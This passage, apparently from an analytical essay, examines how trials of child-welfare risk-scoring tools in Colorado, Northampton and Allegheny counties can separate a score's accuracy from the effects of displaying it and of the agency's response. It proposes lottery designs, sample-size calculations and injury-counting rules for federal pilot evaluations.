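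Scores that researchers have calculated for old referrals are also free of a display effect, but hidden scores come from the same months, staff and model version as the scores on display. The main weakness of hidden scores is that the same teams handled both arms, so seeing some families' scores could have changed how staff judged families whose scores they couldn't see. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this on days when more of the other families had visible scores, although their estimates are imprecise.

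In the control arm, the agency investigated about the same share of families at every score. This is unusual. Allegheny's screeners investigated high scorers more often than low scorers even before they had a tool. In the Colorado county, the law and the current allegation, which the score leaves out, mostly determine whether the agency investigates. Many high scorers also already have an open case, so a new investigation would add less.

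Investigating high and low scorers at the same rate removes one source of bias. Suppose investigations prevent no harm but add five recorded hospital visits for every 100 children investigated. If the agency investigates 30% of each group, it adds 1.5 visits per 100 children to both, and the difference between them stays the same. At Allegheny County's rates with the tool, investigations with this effect would create a gap of about three visits per 100 children.

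The extra visits cancel out only if an investigation has the same average effect on high and low scorers, and it probably doesn't. Investigators in the control arm judged high scorers to be at greater risk, and more of those children ended up in foster care. Some children who enter care need medical examinations, so suppose that investigations add ten visits per 100 high scorers investigated and two per 100 low scorers investigated. If 30% of each group is investigated, the detection effect adds 3 visits per 100 high scorers and 0.6 per 100 low scorers. If investigations also prevent more injuries among high scorers, the bias could go in the opposite direction.

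Responses to earlier referrals can also still confound the comparison. Among children with a score of 20, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year. A high-scoring child who is screened out may therefore already have a caseworker visiting, whereas most low scorers who are screened out do not. Many control-arm children were also referred again later, and the agency could have investigated those referrals.

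Hiding the scores doesn't remove confounding by poverty or illness either. Most of the children who had been to hospital for one of the six reasons in the six months before the referral were in the top quarter of scores, although the model uses no medical records. The response to the new referral can't have caused those earlier visits, so this is some evidence that the score is valid. But a child with badly controlled asthma may keep going to hospital whatever happens at home, and avoidable asthma visits count towards the harm index.

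Comparing only the children whom teams screened out, or decided not to investigate, comes closest to measuring risk without a response. In the control arm, where staff didn't see the score, screened-out children with a score of 20 had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the arm's average. They went on to have far more harmful hospital visits than most. There were probably only about 100 of these children, and some had open cases. But an investigation can't have caused their visits, because the agency decided not to open one.

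In the display arm, screened-out children with a score of 20 were only about 0.1 standard deviations above the control-arm average. Both arms used the same model, but a researcher who had only the display arm would conclude that a score of 20 barely predicts danger to a screened-out child. This is the clearest evidence from a real agency that showing a score can make it look less accurate, although the p-value for the difference is 0.070.

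### Fewer injuries without more investigations of high scorers

If staff didn't investigate more of the high scorers, harm may have fallen because they chose better among children with similar scores. Suppose 100 children all have a score of 20. Without an investigation, 20 of them would be injured, and investigations prevent half of the injuries that would otherwise occur among the children investigated. Teams investigate 30 of the 100 whether or not they can see the score.

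Without the score, staff choose no better than chance, so they investigate 6 of the 20 children in danger and prevent 3 injuries. With the score, they spend less time piecing together the family's history and more time on what the caller said. They then investigate 12 of the 20 and prevent 6 injuries, so the total number of injuries falls from 17 to 14. All 100 children have the same score, so staff can't have used it to choose among them.

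Grimon and Mills believe that something like this happened. Screened-out children had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower in the display arm than in the control arm, which suggests that teams had become better at recognising children they could safely leave alone. The higher rate of injuries that investigators found on the children they visited also supports this explanation, and it comes from caseworkers' records rather than hospital records.

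With the score available, 63% of the teams' notes also mentioned siblings or custody, compared with 59% without it, and 69% used words about time, such as "prior" or "new", compared with 65%. Almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty. This fits the idea that the tool saved teams some work and left them more attention for the harder parts of the decision, though the changes in wording are small and researchers could have counted many other kinds of word.

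Better choices about which children to investigate reduce harm only if investigations help. About 70% of the children were screened out in each arm. If those screened out in the display arm were 0.06 standard deviations safer than those in the control arm, the investigated children must have started out about 0.14 more at risk, because the two arms were alike overall. Yet the investigated children in the display arm fared slightly better than those in the control arm. By this rough arithmetic, each investigation in the display arm must have reduced harm by about 0.17 standard deviations more than one in the control arm. That is a large effect, more than a third of the difference between children who went into foster care and children who didn't. It may be right, but the same result would appear if chance had exaggerated the overall fall in harm.

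Grimon and Mills's subgroup analysis is weaker supporting evidence than it looks. They drew a thousand random subgroups of children and found that harm fell most where screening improved most. For each extra standard deviation by which harm fell among screened-out children, it fell by 0.72 among all the children in the subgroup. But screened-out children make up 70% of the total. If a subgroup's screened-out children happened to have fewer hospital visits in the display arm, its overall figure would fall by about 0.7 times as much, even if investigations achieved nothing.

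The score could have had these effects without being accurate. If the benefit came from prompting staff to think about the family's past, a random number might have worked nearly as well. Grimon and Mills say they can't rule out that the prompt helped "regardless of its magnitude", where "its" refers to the score.

There are signs that seeing the score did affect teams' decisions. In the control arm, the investigation rate for Black children with below-median scores was more than 40 percentage points higher than for other children with such scores. Most of that gap disappeared when teams could see the score, so low scores seem to have reassured them. However, only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Even if the score influenced teams, that shows that they believed it, not that it was accurate. The evidence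 that the score tracks harm comes from the control arm, where nobody could see it.

### The Douglas County trial and its returning families

The other Colorado trial took place in Douglas County, where Maria Fitzpatrick and two co-authors tested a similar tool. They published the results in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. The trial examined whether access to the score changed investigations, repeat referrals, foster placements and the time that teams took to decide. The tool's developers had checked its accuracy separately, by comparing scores with severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents at least 60 days after a referral. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), by the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, describes that comparison.

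Teams shown the score spent slightly less time on discussions. They were slightly more likely to investigate high scorers and about as likely as before to screen out low scorers. The researchers couldn't draw firm conclusions about what happened to the children afterwards, partly because of the pandemic and partly because of how they had assigned the score.

They randomised teams by day instead of randomising families, so a family referred again on another day could get a different assignment. With an even chance each time, a team sees the score at least once for half of the families with one referral, three-quarters of those with two, and seven-eighths of those with three. The average child in Grimon and Mills's county had 2.2 referrals during the trial, so this is a serious problem.

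Suppose that 600 families have one referral each and 5% of them later have a child placed in foster care, while another 400 families have three referrals each and a 20% placement rate. Suppose also that showing the score has no effect on placements. If researchers compare families by whether a team ever saw their score, the 650 families whose score was seen have 85 placements, or 13%, and the other 350 have 25, or 7%. Showing the score seems to have almost doubled the placement rate, but only because families with more referrals were more likely to have their score seen.

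To avoid this bias, researchers can compare families by their first assignment. In the example, both groups then have a placement rate of 11%, which correctly shows no effect. But teams will later see the scores of many families in both groups, including three-quarters of the control families that have three referrals, so the comparison measures only the effect of seeing the score at the first referral. An agency that wants to adopt a tool needs to know the effect of always having the score, which researchers can measure by keeping each household in one arm.

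### What caseworkers said about the scores

During the trial, Douglas County allowed researchers to film some of the screening meetings. Wildeman and his co-authors transcribed 41 of them, covering 207 referrals. Teams could see a score for some of these referrals. They spent about 12 minutes on each referral, reviewing and discussing the family's history and the new report, and opened the tool only after reaching an initial view.

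By then the score rarely mattered. When it agreed with the team's view, the team noted this and moved on. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me". The team often had sensible reasons for discounting a score that disagreed with its view. It screened out one child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the concerns behind the score. In some other cases, a family with a high score was already working with a social worker or a substance abuse counsellor. A child with a high score whom staff screen out may therefore be getting plenty of help.

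The researchers found only two decisions that changed. In one, a team had planned to screen out an unclear allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker persuaded the others to look again at cuts that nobody could explain. In the other, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

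Wildeman and his co-authors also found no association between scores and decisions in the 207 referrals. They take this to confirm that the scores seldom led staff to reconsider, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm it. The estimate is compatible with the odds of investigation being three times as high for a child who scores 20 as for one who scores 1, and also with their being much lower. Nor would the lack of an association show that displaying the score had no effect. Grimon and Mills found no association in either arm of their trial, yet harm differed between the arms.

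The transcripts make it harder to see how showing a score could prevent a fifth of injuries. If about half of the 207 referrals came with a score, teams changed roughly 2% of the decisions for which they saw one. At that rate, teams in the display arm of the other trial would have changed about 70 decisions. That arm had about 88 fewer injury admissions than expected from the control arm, so each changed decision would have had to prevent more than one admission on average.

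This may be because the two counties used the score at different points. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, someone looked up the score after reading out the allegation, and the team then talked until everyone agreed. The score could therefore have shaped the whole discussion without anyone changing a decision they had already made. Douglas County had also only just introduced its tool, and some staff admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. Or the true effect on injuries may be much smaller than 21%.

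### Northampton County and the effect of placement

Staff in Northampton County responded quite differently. Baron and colleagues ran a trial there, covering 4,752 referrals, that tested showing the score to the supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Showing it led to more foster placements and services for children with the highest scores, and to fewer later referrals. Over the trial's 14 months, the agency treated children with lower scores much as before, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

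So showing the score can have its effect through high scorers in one county and not in another, depending on who sees the score, at what stage, and what they can do about it. In Colorado, hospital visits fell and repeat referrals hardly changed, whereas in Northampton the benefit was a fall in repeat referrals. The two results are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

The Northampton result is also harder to read as a gain in safety, because placement itself can reduce referrals. A mother whose son is in foster care can't be reported for leaving him alone in the flat. If his teacher is worried about him, she may ring his caseworker instead of the hotline. Complaints about foster carers may bypass the ordinary screening teams, as they did in the county that Grimon and Mills studied.

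Suppose that 1,000 children have high scores, and that 40% of those who stay at home get another referral, compared with 10% of those in foster care. Without the score, the agency places 100 children in foster care, and 370 of the 1,000 get another referral. With the score, it places 150, and 355 get another referral. Referrals have fallen by 4% although nobody has made any home safer. We can't tell from the count of referrals how many of the 50 extra children escaped real danger and how many were safe where they were.

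Leaving the placed children out of the analysis would bias the comparison further. If supervisors who see the score place more of the children in greatest danger, the children who remain at home in that arm will be safer on average than those in the other arm, and will have fewer referrals for that reason alone.

Comparing the two changes is more useful. Each extra placement can remove at most one child from the group with a later referral, ignoring any effect on siblings. If placements rose by 5 per 1,000 children and the number with another referral fell by 30 per 1,000, placement could account for no more than a sixth of the fall. The rest might come from services that made homes safer, or from caseworkers who dealt with new concerns during their visits, so nobody needed to call the hotline. Injury admissions would help distinguish between these explanations, though even those can change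 when a child moves to a new home and a new doctor.

The trial also provides experimental evidence that showing staff a score can help cause the outcome that such models usually predict. The Allegheny and Colorado models predict removal from home. If Northampton's does too, letting supervisors see the score made the predicted outcome more common among the children with the highest scores and left it about the same among the rest. When tested against later removals, the score would therefore look more accurate in the arm where supervisors could see it, even though random assignment had made the children in the two arms similar.

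## What study would separate the score, its display and the response?

The Colorado and Northampton trials randomised what staff saw and left them free to decide how to respond. To also measure the score's accuracy and the effect of the response, an agency would have to randomise whether it responds for some children.

### Two lotteries

The software calculates a score for every new referral and stores it where nobody can see it. The score uses only the data available that day, whereas a score calculated years later can include entries that staff made after the referral. A lottery then determines which households' scores staff will see, and each household keeps its assignment if someone reports it again. After staff discuss the referral and record their decision, a second lottery determines whether the agency responds, regardless of that decision.

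Most families could not ethically be entered in the second lottery, but this example includes them all to make the design easier to follow. The table gives made-up injury rates for high-scoring children. In each row, staff choose half of the children for a response. The brackets show the rate for the chosen children, then the rate for the others.

| | Agency does not respond | Agency responds |
|---|---|---|
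| Score hidden | 10% (12%, 8%) | 7% (8%, 6%) |
| Score shown | 10% (14%, 6%) | 7% (9%, 5%) |

The "does not respond" column shows that high scorers have a 10% risk without a response. If the same column showed 3% for low scorers, the score would be good at finding children in danger, and the agency's response could not have produced the gap between high and low scorers. The difference between the columns, a fall of three percentage points, is the effect of the response. Researchers can calculate this effect separately for each band of scores.

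The rows show no effect from displaying the score because the second lottery overruled the staff, so the score could not change who got a response. The effect can instead be calculated from the decisions staff recorded. Without the score, staff would have responded to half of the children, whose injury rate with a response is 8%, and left alone the other half, whose rate without one is also 8%, so the overall rate would be 8%. With the score, the half they chose has a rate of 9% with a response and the other half has a rate of 6% without one, which average 7.5%. Showing the score therefore prevents five injuries per 1,000 high scorers, because staff choose better which children to respond to, without choosing more of them.

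Staff may decide carelessly if they know their decisions can be overruled at random. The agency can reduce this risk by letting their decisions stand for a random half of families and telling nobody which half until the decisions are recorded. It can then directly measure the effect of displaying the score in those families.

A trial that randomised only the display would produce only the 8% and 7.5% figures. These fit the table, where the risk without a response is 10% and responses prevent injuries. They fit equally well if the risk is 7% and responses prevent none, because responses might add two recorded visits per 100 children when staff choose without the score and one per 100 when they choose with it. The display effect is half a percentage point in both cases, but the trial can't establish the risk without a response or the effect of responding. If showing the score had changed the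 number of responses, researchers could extrapolate to zero responses, as they do with strict and lenient screeners, but they would need the same assumptions.

### Which responses can an agency leave to chance?

The law rules out the second lottery for many children, including every child in Pennsylvania whose referral alleges abuse. Even where staff have discretion, an agency cannot withhold an investigation from a child who seems to be in danger. A lottery is defensible only if nobody knows which choice is better for the child, or if a service doesn't have room for everyone who qualifies. If a new report or worrying information arrives, staff must be free to act on it, and the researchers should still count the child in the group that the lottery assigned. An ethics board would also have to consider consent, because a family whose referral is screened out often never learns that it was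 referred.

A study could randomise only the referrals on which staff disagree. Two screeners would read each neglect-type referral separately. The agency would follow their decision if they agreed and choose by lottery if they didn't. Chance already affects such cases, because the decision can depend on which screener takes the call.

In the example below, the injury rates are those without an investigation.

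| | Both would screen out | Screeners disagree | Both would investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 30% of children, 4% injury rate | 20% of children, 8% injury rate | 50% of children, rate unknown |
| Low scorers | 70% of children, 2% injury rate | 20% of children, 5% injury rate | 10% of children, rate unknown |

The children whom both screeners would investigate are probably in at least as much danger as those they disagree about. If so, at least 8% of the high scorers in that group would have an injury without an investigation, and the same risk for all high scorers is at least 6.8%. Low scorers could match that only if 44% of those whom both screeners would investigate had an injury. So high scorers are almost certainly at greater risk than low scorers, and the researchers have learned this without withholding an investigation from any child whom both screeners would investigate.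 They still don't know how much investigations help those children, who make up half of the high scorers and probably include most of those in serious danger.

Lotteries for scarce voluntary services are easier to defend, because some families will miss out anyway. Researchers can also use health records to measure the outcomes. *Healthy Beginnings at Home 1.0 Evaluation Final Report* (Stevens, Reat and Santiago, 2021) describes an Ohio programme that researchers at a children's hospital tested in a randomised trial, using interviews and insurance claims. Such a lottery shows what happens to children who aren't offered the service, but not what would happen without an investigation, because the agency can still investigate families in both groups. It also gives no information about children whose scores are too low to qualify.

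An agency with several offices could start showing scores in one office at a time, in random order, and compare the offices that have started with those still waiting. This would help separate the effect of showing scores from the effects of other reforms. Allegheny County launched its tool everywhere at once, so the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) can credit improvements only to the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes". A staggered rollout measures the effect of the display and any rules that come with it. It doesn't show what risk the investigated children would have faced without a response. If there are only a few offices, a problem in one can also distort the result.

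The least controversial option is a silent period before launch, when the software scores every referral for a year or so but nobody sees the scores. Staff work exactly as they did before, so no family loses anything. The agency learns how well the score predicts injuries under its existing practice, and gets a direct measure of risk for the children it screens out. It still doesn't learn what the risk would have been for the children it investigates if it had not responded.

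### Hello Baby and the trial that Allegheny planned

Hello Baby is better suited to a lottery than a hotline is, because a high score leads to an offer of help that the family can refuse. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) describes three tiers. All new parents can use a website and a support line. Outreach workers from neighbourhood family centres contact those with moderate needs. The Priority tier offers families with the most complex needs support from a social worker and a family engagement specialist. Lysy's *Hello Baby*, a retelling of a federal profile of the programme, reports that a score of 17 or 18 leads to the middle tier and a score of 19 or 20 to the Priority tier, which at first required a 20.

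In its application for a federal grant, Allegheny County (2020) planned a randomised trial of the Priority offer. Each year, 240 high-need families would get the offer and 110 would not, though the second group could still use other community services. The outcomes included confirmed maltreatment, removals, emergency visits and hospital stays. The control group would have shown what happens to very high scorers without the offer. The trial could not have tested the score across the whole scale, because the randomisation left out everyone with a lower score.

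The planned sample was too small. According to the application, 300 children would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. By the usual formula, that would take about 1,050 children split equally between two groups, or about 1,220 with the planned split. With 300 children, the chance would have been only about 40%. But the county expected 350 eligible births a year at its main maternity hospital, so it could have reached 1,220 in three and a half years.

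The evaluation that followed didn't use a lottery. At the launch in September 2020, Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that the county would balance rigour against its duty to serve as many families as funding allowed. By February 2024, the evaluators planned to compare children born before and after the launch, according to slides in Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* (2024).

The duty to serve families is a good reason to fill every place, and a lottery can do that. For more than a year, the county offered the intensive tiers only in a pilot area with about a quarter of its population, so families elsewhere with the same scores weren't offered them. A lottery among families would have been awkward because outreach teams work from particular neighbourhoods, but the county could have helped just as many families by drawing lots to decide which family centres started first.

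*Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) reports that investigations and confirmed investigations fell significantly after the launch, but placements in foster care did not. The researchers are confident that the changes are meaningful, but say that the effect would need to last to support a stronger causal claim. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) cites the fall in investigations to support its claim that prevention has reduced the use of foster care, but the result does not support that claim.

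Other changes could have contributed to the fall. The programme began six months into the pandemic, and in 2023 the county started to offer services during investigations without first opening a case. Confirmed maltreatment also depends heavily on how the agency works. According to the county's grant application, the share of referred children with a confirmed finding rose from 25% in 2015 to 40% in 2017, before Hello Baby existed, and it's unlikely that children's lives became so much more dangerous in two years.

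The county expects families to get help through other channels instead of child protection. If they do, investigations should fall even if children are no safer. Data on hospital injuries could show whether children are safer. The original plan included hospital visits, but Huhr and colleagues report only investigations and placements.

Refusals make any effect harder to find. *Hello Baby* (Lery and Benatar, 2026) reports that by 2023 outreach staff had reached 79% of Priority families and that 41% of the families reached had enrolled, which is about 32% of all Priority families. Only 36% of the enrolled families used further services. Because families choose whether to enrol, researchers should compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't. If enrolling lowers a child's risk of injury by one percentage point, the offer lowers the average risk by about 0.32 points. Dividing that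 by 32% recovers the effect on families who accept, provided the offer does nothing for those who refuse. The comparison wouldn't show how much the programme could have helped the families who refused it.

### How many children would it take?

For two groups with injury rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is:

children per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall in injuries from 5% to 4% requires about 6,700 children per group. Siblings in the same home face many of the same dangers, so a second child from the same family adds less information than a child from another family. With two siblings per family and a correlation of 0.4 between their outcomes, the number required rises by 40%, to about 9,400 per group, or nearly 19,000 in total. This is about four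 times as many children as in the Colorado trial that used hospital records.

The three effects in the first example need very different numbers, shown here with the same allowance for siblings.

| What the study tests | Injury rates it compares | Children per group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether high scorers are at greater risk than low scorers without a response | 10% and 3% | 270 |
| Whether a response protects high scorers | 10% and 7% | 1,900 |
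| Whether showing the score protects high scorers | 8% and 7.5% | 63,000 |

Testing the score's accuracy requires the fewest children but is the hardest to do ethically, because the agency must leave some children with high scores alone. A trial that shows or hides the score raises far fewer ethical problems, but showing it changes the outcome for so few children that one county would probably never have enough children for the trial. A smaller trial can succeed if staff respond more strongly to the score than in this example, or if using the score prevents much more harm.

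Allegheny County received referrals about 15,666 children in 2017, according to its grant application. By rough arithmetic, about 1,900 of them would have been high scorers on the neglect track. The county could enrol the 3,800 children needed to test the response in two years if every high scorer were eligible, or in ten years if only those screeners disagreed about were eligible and they made up a fifth of high scorers. Detecting a difference in the response's effect between high and low scorers would take about four times as many children as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

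Refusals increase the required sample size further. If only 32% of families enrol and enrolment cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, a trial of the offer would need about 71,000 children per group, even without adjusting for siblings. The two groups together would exceed ten years of births in Allegheny County.

A trial is more practical if it starts with families at higher risk, as Vaithianathan and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on the Hello Baby model. About 20% of the babies with scores in the model's top 5% were removed from home by age three. If every family accepted the offer, a trial could detect a fall from 20% to 16% with about 1,400 children per group. Removal is therefore a tempting outcome to use, even though the agency's own decisions influence it.

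### Rules for counting injuries

Follow-up should start on the day of the lottery in every group. If it started at the investigator's first visit, researchers would miss injuries between the lottery and the visit, but only among children who were investigated. In Hello Baby, follow-up should start when the county runs the model, about six weeks after birth. Among 12,062 babies in the evaluators' 2021 data, 17 had a foster placement as their first recorded event after birth, and 16 of those were in the highest risk tier. Any placement made before the county ran the model can't count as a successful prediction.

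Grimon and Mills left out all hospital visits in the first 30 days. Researchers could instead ask doctors who don't know which group a child is in to judge whether each early injury happened before the lottery, and then report the results with and without those 30 days.

A study should keep children who enter foster care in the analysis and count the injuries they have while in care. It should also report how much time each group spent in care, because fewer injuries among children in care don't show that the agency made any home safer.

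Because children move, researchers need records from every hospital in the state and, near a border, from the neighbouring state. Insurance claims cover visits to any hospital but end when the child's coverage ends. Children in foster care usually have Medicaid, so removing an uninsured child from home can bring previously unrecorded visits into the claims and make the response appear to cause them. Researchers also need death records, because a child who dies at home may never reach a hospital.

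Random assignment doesn't remove the detection effect, so the main outcome should be injuries that nearly any parent would take to hospital, such as a broken thigh bone or a serious burn. If a response increases recorded bruises but reduces broken bones, closer attention probably explains the extra bruises.

Appendicitis would be a better placebo outcome than cancer because it is more common. Neither maltreatment nor a caseworker's visit should cause it, so a difference between the groups would suggest gaps in the records or a fault in the randomisation. A second check could use conditions that doctors find at routine appointments, such as poor eyesight. If children who get a response have more of these diagnoses, contact with the agency has probably led to more medical attention.

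Researchers should register all these rules before the first lottery, including one main outcome, the length of follow-up and how they will account for siblings. They should also use the same version of the model throughout. If the agency changes the model's weights halfway through, a score of 18 will mean different things in the two halves of the study.

### Could the federal pilots answer the question?

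The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires federal grantees to evaluate their projects, but it does not require an evaluation that could separate the score from the response. Applicants had to explain how they would track progress, measure activities and outcomes, and use the results to improve the project. They also had to explain how they would monitor the model, adjust its weights and check its risk thresholds. Neither the application instructions nor the scoring criteria call for a comparison group, random assignment or hospital records.

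Evaluation counted for 10 of the 120 points, the same as the bonus for joining or intending to join a federal foster care initiative. Organisational capacity counted for 40. Each award is between $400,000 and $600,000 over three years and has to cover the model's development, launch, monitoring and evaluation. The evaluation of Hello Baby alone cost $1.5 million over five years, according to Allegheny County's *Award Details*, and didn't include a randomised trial.

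An agency that meets only the minimum requirements could report that high scorers later had more removals or repeat referrals, and that these outcomes changed after the launch. Neither finding would show what the risk would have been without a response.

The pilots have an advantage in size. ACF chose Texas, Ohio, New Jersey, North Carolina, Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. If high scorers make up 15% of reported children, a study would need 840,000 reported children to find the 126,000 high scorers required to detect the small display effect in the example. That is about an eighth of the seven million children reported nationally each year, so several large states could plausibly reach it together. They would need a common protocol, and enough of them would have to use their scores at the hotline, though the grants also allow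 other uses, such as managing workloads and recruiting foster carers.

A silent period would add little work for any of them, because they have to test their models before launch anyway. The grants also make a defensible lottery possible. One of their aims, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), is to identify low-risk families whom agencies can safely divert from the child welfare system. An agency that intends to stop investigating certain low scorers could start with a random half of them, where the law allows. This would expose fewer children to a possible mistake than diverting them all at once. It would also measure the low scorers' risk without an investigation, though the same risk for high scorers would remain unknown.

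The projects were due to start on 30 September 2026, so there may still be time to add these features. Under the grant terms, the federal Children's Bureau reviews and approves each project's planning stages and helps to coordinate its evaluation. It could ask every site that uses a hotline score to run a silent period, randomise the display by household and link the results to statewide hospital records. Three years is a short time to build a model, run it silently and follow children after a trial. The sites would probably have to accept six months of injury data or find money to continue after the grants end.
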